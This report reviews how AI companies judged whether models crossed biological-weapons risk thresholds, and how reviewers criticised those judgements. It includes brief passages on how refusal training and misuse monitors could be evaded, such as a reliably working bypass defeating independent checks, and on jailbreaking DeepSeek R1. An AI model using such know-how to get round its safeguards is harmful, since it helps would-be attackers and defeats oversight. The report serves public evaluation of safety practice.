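Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first critical capability level for CBRN if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google also sets alert thresholds well below its critical levels, so that if a model stays under the alert threshold, its successors are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests.

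Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), places Gemini 2.5 Pro below the critical level. Experts judged its answers to be detailed, accurate and of some help beyond an ordinary web search. But the model did not "consistently or completely" get a person through the key bottlenecks.

Anthropic's red-teamers had described Claude Opus 4 similarly, saying it helped substantially with some parts of the process but was seriously mistaken about others. Google concluded that its model had not reached the threshold because of the gaps in what it could do, while Anthropic decided that Opus 4 helped enough that it could not rule its threshold out. The models may have differed, but the companies also applied different burdens of proof. Google's reason also sets a higher standard than its own definition of the threshold, since a model could significantly assist someone without getting them through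 every bottleneck.

Google came closer to Anthropic's approach with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that pursues several lines of reasoning at once. The company ran a full set of tests because the model was exceptionally different from earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold and that Google needed further study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, Google added monitoring, account restrictions and other protections as a precaution.

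The alert threshold let Google state this uncertainty openly, while OpenAI's framework had no intermediate status for ChatGPT agent. But Google withheld the details of its threat models, so outsiders can't judge how close Deep Think was to the critical level.

### Grok 4 and the differences between thresholds

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, gives VCT scores of 60% through the API and 71% through the website, both with safeguards removed. xAI compared these scores with the experts' 22.1%, but it had used only the questions without images, while the experts' average covers both kinds. SecureBio's results, in which Grok 4 performed about as well as o3 and gpt-5-thinking, are a better guide to how it compared with other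 models. Grok 4 also scored 44–47% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where experts score 38.4%.

xAI described biology as its area of highest concern. Citing Brent and McKelvey, it wrote that leading models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to creating biological weapons. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made such a strong claim about its own models. Yet xAI assigned Grok 4 no capability level. It added filters for biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low.

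Companies' classifications differ partly because they measure uplift against different baselines. Google compares a person using the model with one who uses no generative AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's baseline as textbooks, the internet and existing AI. The same model could therefore offer substantial uplift by Google's standard but almost none by Meta's.

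The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers, because only one, on AI research, was numerical. Two careful teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps.

Despite these differences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all went from denying that their models had dangerous biological capabilities to saying that they might, in about three months, as *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply more anxious than the others. But it is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because the companies relied on several of the same benchmarks and because it is easier to restrict a product once competitors have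 restricted theirs.

### Anthropic's decision remained unsettled

Anthropic had called its protections for Claude Opus 4 provisional, but 16 months later it still had not established whether the model needed them. In its Transparency Hub summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" its threshold for help with known weapons. This applies to Opus 4 as well. Anthropic could still think it quite likely that its newer models are over the threshold, because the statement is only about full confidence.

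By then Anthropic had rewritten the threshold. Its 2026 policy replaced CBRN-3 with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons.
- CB-2 covers help with developing new weapons, which requires rare expertise and judgement.

CB-1 describes the same person as CBRN-3 and keeps the word "significantly", but it omits radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's summary of CB-1 also omits a requirement from the main text of the old policy that the model help with deploying weapons as well as making them. The new threshold is therefore probably no harder to reach for biological weapons than the old one, so it is more striking that Anthropic remained unsure.

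Anthropic treated all the Claude models it released between July and October 2026 as having CB-1 capabilities. This includes the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, for which it ran only automated tests and no trials with experts or other participants. In May 2025, Anthropic had tried to show that its smaller model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need the stronger protections that Haiku 5.5 now has.

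Anthropic classified newer models partly by how it had treated older ones. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because the model was about as capable as predecessors it had "conservatively treated" the same way. This is consistent, since equally capable models should have the same protections. But it means the later classifications are not new evidence that Opus 4 was over the threshold. If Anthropic intends to keep the protections anyway, it also has less reason to pay for an experiment that would settle the question.

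Anthropic did conclude that none of these models crosses CB-2. Expert red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 had weak new ideas and poor strategic judgement, and that it misjudged how certain it should be. Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented research papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. These errors also matter for CB-1, because novices are the least likely to notice them.

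As a further precaution, Anthropic nevertheless restricts the use of Opus 5.5 for some biology research that has legitimate uses but could also cause harm. It applies the same restrictions to Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which it considered less capable of developing new weapons. Anthropic still treats stronger and weaker models differently, as it did with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but the distinction now concerns advanced research rather than help to novices.

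### OpenAI went on "treating" models as High

OpenAI's position had also changed little by April 2026. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High in biology, as it had with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It did not claim to have established that GPT-5.5 had reached the threshold.

A year after o3, the usual tests were still inconclusive. Like its predecessors, GPT-5.5 beat the median virologist at troubleshooting, but it scored below the experts' consensus score on ProtocolQA. It also scored below the consensus score of 80% on tacit knowledge, although GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power per question, reached 81.67%.

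OpenAI had started to publish numerical limits for some newer tests:

| Test | Level that would cause concern | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the one protein in five that binds to a target | 50% | 0.4% |
| Designing DNA sequences, compared with a free design program | Better in 80% of cases | Better in 13.8% |
| General biochemistry | 30 points above the previous model | 1.35 points above |

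Outsiders can check these results against a standard, which they could rarely do in 2025. But the first two tests cover specialised design work, so they provide little evidence about how much the models help novices. The biochemistry limit compares each model only with the one before, so it would miss gains that build up slowly over several models, which had worried OpenAI when it classified ChatGPT agent.

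SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later version beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive, partly because it often refused. SecureBio also found that the model withheld practical details more reliably than OpenAI's previous leading model, but did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. SecureBio's main remaining concern was that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning.

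The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GPT-5.5, including a version with fewer refusals. Working with other parts of the government, it examined whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios. It found no broad increase in capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This result suggests progress in those scenarios had been slow since August 2025, but it can't show whether either model meaningfully helps novices.

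### Attempted misuse and the absence of attacks

Evidence of attempted misuse would help show how large the danger is, and the companies are best placed to collect it. OpenAI monitors for misuse and may report users to the police in extreme cases, according to BGR's *Here's why ChatGPT needs to know how to make bioweapons* (2025).

OpenAI said that its systems were working, but BGR's account includes no number of attempts and no specific cases. Few people may have tried, the filters may have stopped many attempts, or some attempts may have passed the filters unnoticed. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because a virologist and a would-be attacker can ask the same question. It would also leave out anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer.

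The absence of a known attack is even less informative. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

P(no attack) = e^(−λ*t*)

Righetti's figures imply about 0.008 lone-wolf attacks a year without further progress in AI, and about 0.053 in his main AI scenario. Over the 1.4 years from the release of Claude Opus 4 to early October 2026, the chance of no attack would be about 99% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one. If no attack occurred in that time, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 48%. The lower rate would become ten times as likely as the higher one only after roughly 50 years without an attack.

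This calculation also assumes that safeguards have no effect. If safeguards stopped some people from trying or succeeding, we would expect few attacks even if the models would be dangerous without them.

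## Published reviews and criticisms of the decisions

Most reviewers of the three decisions wrote within weeks of a release, long before Active Site published its wet-lab trial results. They had the companies' documents, some benchmarks and a few older experiments. Some thought the companies had acted on weak evidence, while others thought they had acted too late or protected their models badly.

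### Whether the evidence was too weak

The most detailed sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first appeared in December 2024, before any of the decisions. Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and twelve co-authors concluded that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and that the available studies suggested no immediate risk from the models of the time.

For language models, they relied mainly on four studies in which people used a model to plan an attack: an exercise with students, RAND's planning exercise, and one trial each by OpenAI and Anthropic.

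| Study | Participants | Compared with internet only? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise (2023) | 9–12 students with no scientific training | No | Possible uplift |
| RAND (2024) | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

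Peppin and colleagues were right that this was too little evidence to support strong claims. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, so the field still depended heavily on one group of specialists in 2025.

Their case for treating these results as reassuring was weaker. They wrote that every study with an internet-only comparison had found a non-significant increase, but their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. A small study can also easily miss a real effect. If OpenAI gave half of each group access to GPT-4, it was comparing 25 people with 25 others. For a comparison of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 0.8 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.6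 that OpenAI treated as large in its 2025 quizzes.

Their other main argument was that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the result, and no published study had linked a model's help with information to success at these later stages. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

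That estimate supports the sceptics only if AI models can't help many more people qualify. If an AI model helped one in a thousand of the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's risk model to qualify, it would add 20,000 people, an increase of two thirds. The small number of capable people today is therefore also a reason to worry about anything that might increase it.

The final version of the paper came out in June 2025, a month after Opus 4, but it included the same four studies and no model newer than Claude 3, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's decision was right. Four of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which build language models and would be burdened by stricter rules, although most of the others were academics. But the authors' demand for evidence beyond written plans looks justified, because when Active Site ran its trial in a real laboratory,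 the benefit to novices was modest at most.

In the same month, Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' tests for biological risk. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

These two findings are consistent because they address different questions. Strong evidence of danger would have to show that the model can very likely enable amateurs, whereas Anthropic's policy justifies the precaution as long as nobody can show that this is very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 30% can say that the model has been proved neither dangerous nor safe. A reader can also accept most of what Peppin and colleagues wrote and still support Anthropic's decision.

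If the tests reveal little, though, the case for a precaution depends mostly on what we would have believed without them, and a developer that ran no tests would be even less able to rule out the danger. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Because the system is voluntary, the burden falls on the companies that test. Yet any of these four with a model as capable as Opus 4 had at least as much reason to take precautions as Anthropic did.

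### What outsiders could not check

Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They considered Google DeepMind's and Meta's reporting even thinner. Anthropic's reporting grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, while OpenAI's section on o3 and o4-mini was shorter than its sections on some earlier models.

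Even with Anthropic's ten pages, Ho and Berg felt they could do little more than take the company's word. Besides the withheld rubric and the 125% limit in Anthropic's planning trial, they noted that companies often didn't report who the testers were or how hard they had tried to draw out a model's abilities. In its report on o3, for instance, OpenAI mentions biological red-teaming of the safeguards but doesn't say whether the red-teamers were experts.

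These gaps are more serious because companies have an incentive to test lightly or report less. A company that finds a dangerous capability has to pay for protections and may annoy its customers. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI still reported results that made their own releases more expensive. This is some evidence of good faith, but the public would not hear about a company that had found something similar and kept quiet.

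Ho and Berg accepted the need for some secrecy and noted that the right amount of disclosure depends on whether the report is for scientists, policymakers or the company's own managers. Secrecy is most justified for rubrics and sample answers, which would show an attacker which steps matter most, and much less justified for the testers' qualifications.

Ho and Berg suggested trusting outside evaluators more, such as SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, these groups often don't get a model before its release, and they publish less often than companies release models. Some of their reports don't name the models they tested. As a result, people rarely know how one company's model would do on another's test. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could say how people using o4-mini would have scored in Anthropic's planning trial.

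Another solution is to show the sensitive material to an independent reviewer who publishes only a verdict. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly did this. Anthropic planned to share its private list of worrying capabilities with government AI safety institutes and an industry body, and promised to commission an outside review about once a year. But the review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had received the test report but would not have to judge whether an uplift of 2.53 was close enough to a limit of 2.8 to cause concern. Under Anthropic's later policy, outside reviewers read the unredacted risk reports.

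### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete. He accused the company of abandoning a promise by releasing the model under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, had committed it "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

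An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After Lovely published the article, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to detect when a model was getting close to those thresholds.

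The policy that Anthropic had in force on 22 May, together with its testing report for Opus 4, shows how much of ASL-4 it had defined:

| Part of ASL-4 | What Anthropic had published |
|---|---|
| Biological capability threshold | Raising a team with the skills of entry-level biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme |
| Tests for warning signs | None in the policy, three sets of biological tests in the report on Opus 4 |
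| Protections | A one-line aim for security (stopping theft by states), with more detail to follow |

Anthropic was therefore right about the thresholds, but Lovely was right that the policy contained no tests. But Anthropic's two answers don't fit together well. Since October 2024, an ASL has meant a set of protections rather than a level of capability, and the protections for ASL-4 were the least developed part.

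In the policy's change log entry for 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define evaluations for the next level in advance. It explained that capabilities don't come grouped into neat levels, and said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Anthropic therefore did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4, because it had withdrawn the commitment 52 days earlier.

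This criticism is weaker than an accusation of breaking a promise, but it is still fair. According to Lovely, the original commitment applied before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, not just before it released one. Anthropic had probably started training Opus 4 by the end of March, though it may not have known then that the model would need ASL-3. The change was also easy to miss, because Anthropic's web page of past versions describes the March revision as "minor updates" and doesn't mention the dropped commitment. The removal appears only in the change log and a marked-up copy of the policy.

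The practical damage was probably small, because Anthropic tested Opus 4 against the next threshold, and those results were more consistent than those for ASL-3. Lovely worried more broadly that a company can rewrite its own limits when they become inconvenient. Anthropic answered that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to keep the company accountable. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a rule from the October 2024 version of the policy that also requires the company to publish each new version before it takes effect and log the differences.

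This process makes changes traceable but doesn't prevent them. Lovely also questioned the trust's role. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors. The list doesn't show how many of the four the trust had chosen, and Anthropic had not replied to Lovely's question when he published. Nobody outside the company can enforce the policy, so the main penalty for breaking it is damage to Anthropic's reputation.

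### The change to Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's second change, version 2.2 of its policy, took effect on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out. It narrowed the list of people from whom ASL-3 security must protect the model's weights.

The standard covers theft by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees, among others. Until May, the only employees it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them. It defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

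Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees can request access, which Anthropic has not published. In 2024 Anthropic planned to replace lasting access to the weights with temporary access that other employees would have to approve. This is a sensible precaution, but the standard would still exclude employees who can request temporary access, because they also count as sophisticated insiders.

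Critics also worried that outsiders, such as a criminal group, might steal the weights by taking over an employee's account. A company that isn't secure against its own staff may therefore not be secure against hackers either. Some disputed whether "insiders" could include people who work for the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. The term more naturally means Anthropic's own employees and contractors, in which case the standard would still cover cloud staff.

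Anthropic's justification was that theft accounts for little of the risk from amateurs. This is plausible, since someone with a basic science degree probably could not steal a closely guarded file from an AI company. But someone else might steal the model for commercial reasons, then pass it on or leak it to people who could never have stolen it themselves.

The timing led to a more serious suspicion, that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. Under its policy, the stronger security applies as soon as the company finds that it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. If it reached that finding before 14 May, Anthropic had to meet the earlier standard or use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. It may well have done so, and no public evidence shows that it broke the rule, but outsiders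 can't confirm that it complied.

Anthropic has admitted breaches before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These admissions make a concealed breach somewhat less likely, but Anthropic considered these lapses to pose minimal risk, so it had little to lose by reporting them.

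### Whether OpenAI met its own standard

OpenAI's framework requires a model with High capability to have safeguards against misuse and security controls that protect its weights. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the newsletter version of a LessWrong post on the release, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had implemented the High security controls. The system card has one paragraph on security. The post argued that OpenAI's standard was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside", but did not say that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

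This is a narrower criticism than calling the protections inadequate. The post rated OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's. It described the safeguards against misuse as moderately robust. OpenAI reported that training the model to refuse had prevented harmful answers to 88% of the inputs in one test set and 97% in another, and it gave a figure of 84% for its automated monitor on a third.

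These figures could mean very different things in practice. Suppose that each harmful request has a 12% chance of getting past the training and, independently, a 16% chance of getting past the monitor. About 2% of requests would then succeed, and the chance that the monitor would miss all of the first five would be

0.16⁵ ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. OpenAI could suspend the account long before the user had learned much, since it expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help. But if a user found a method that worked reliably, the chances would not be independent, and the fifth request would be as likely to succeed as the first. The post considered this the weakest point in OpenAI's case. It also doubted that suspensions would stop people who could open another account. Outside testers had found weaknesses before the release, and OpenAI had fixed them, which left it unclear how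 hard it would be to find new ones.

Teran was much more positive about the same release in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of risk, publishing so much about its tests, and focusing on patterns of use over time. OpenAI had designed its system to block requests with no legitimate purpose, give only general answers to those that might be either harmful or legitimate, and leave basic science mostly unrestricted.

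Teran and the LessWrong post differ in tone but mostly agree about what remained uncertain. Teran asked how well the system would withstand attempts to get around it, how quickly OpenAI would detect a malicious user, and how it would vet researchers who needed fuller access. She thought the real test would be how the system performed over the following months. OpenAI deserved credit for its decision and the design of its safeguards, but nobody could judge on the day of release how well the safeguards worked. However, OpenAI could have said more straight away about the security of the weights.

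### Publicity, regulation and timing

A warning that a product might help someone make a weapon is also a claim that the product is very capable. It may encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. US Vice President J.D. Vance has argued that Americans should be sceptical when big technology companies ask for AI regulation, because the rules tend to crush start-ups and strengthen established firms. He was speaking about the industry in general, not these three releases.

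Some evidence supports this suspicion. Anthropic openly says in its policy that it hopes to set an industry standard and inform regulation. Its executives could also sound more alarming in interviews than the company did in its documents. According to Obsolete, chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". In its announcement that day, Anthropic said only that it could not clearly rule out the risk.

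A warning can benefit a company and still be true. A company interested only in publicity could have issued the warning without adding protections, which cost money and blocked some legitimate questions. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI said releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". He too had an interest in saying so, so the test results are better evidence than anyone's motives.

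*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published in August 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, replied directly to Vance's argument. It accepted that people might distrust the industry in general but called the concern about biological weapons "grounded in good sense". It cited Mark Zuckerberg, who usually opposes AI regulation but had acknowledged that this risk deserved special attention. His view is better evidence than a warning from a company that favours regulation, though it is still one executive's opinion.

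CSIS overstated its case, however. It wrote that models were "rapidly approaching or even exceeding critical security thresholds", although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said that any model exceeded one. One of its examples was an Anthropic employee who scored 91% in a planning trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above the company's 80% limit. But the limit applied to group averages, which CSIS acknowledged were lower, so its evidence supports only the claim that models were approaching the thresholds.

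It also argued that biological weapons have been getting easier to make for decades. The US programme in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with fewer than two dozen technical members, though its attempts failed. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated an extinct relative of smallpox for about $100,000. None of these people used a language model, so the trend is not evidence of uplift from AI. It does suggest that novices face fewer obstacles than in the past, which makes any additional help more important.

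Other critics thought the companies had acted too late. Brent and McKelvey's claims about 2024 models imply this, and the LessWrong post on ChatGPT agent argued that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 either. Earlier models' VCT scores support this view, but if such scores are too weak to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, they are also too weak to show that its predecessors were. The later trial of mid-2025 models suggests that a delay of a few months made little difference to what novices could do in a laboratory.

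Any delay matters more where a developer adds no protections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information useful for biological weapons, according to CSIS. Amodei runs a competing company, but CSIS also cited tests in which DeepSeek's R1 was easier to trick into giving harmful answers than Western models. After the release of ChatGPT agent, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) repeated a warning from the newsletter Transformer that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

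CSIS did not want to rely on voluntary safeguards alone. It recommended stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders and more government testing of specialised biological design tools, which Peppin and colleagues had also wanted researchers to examine more closely. It also called for proper funding of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose budget the Trump administration was proposing to cut. The center was one of the few bodies outside the companies able to test their models before release.
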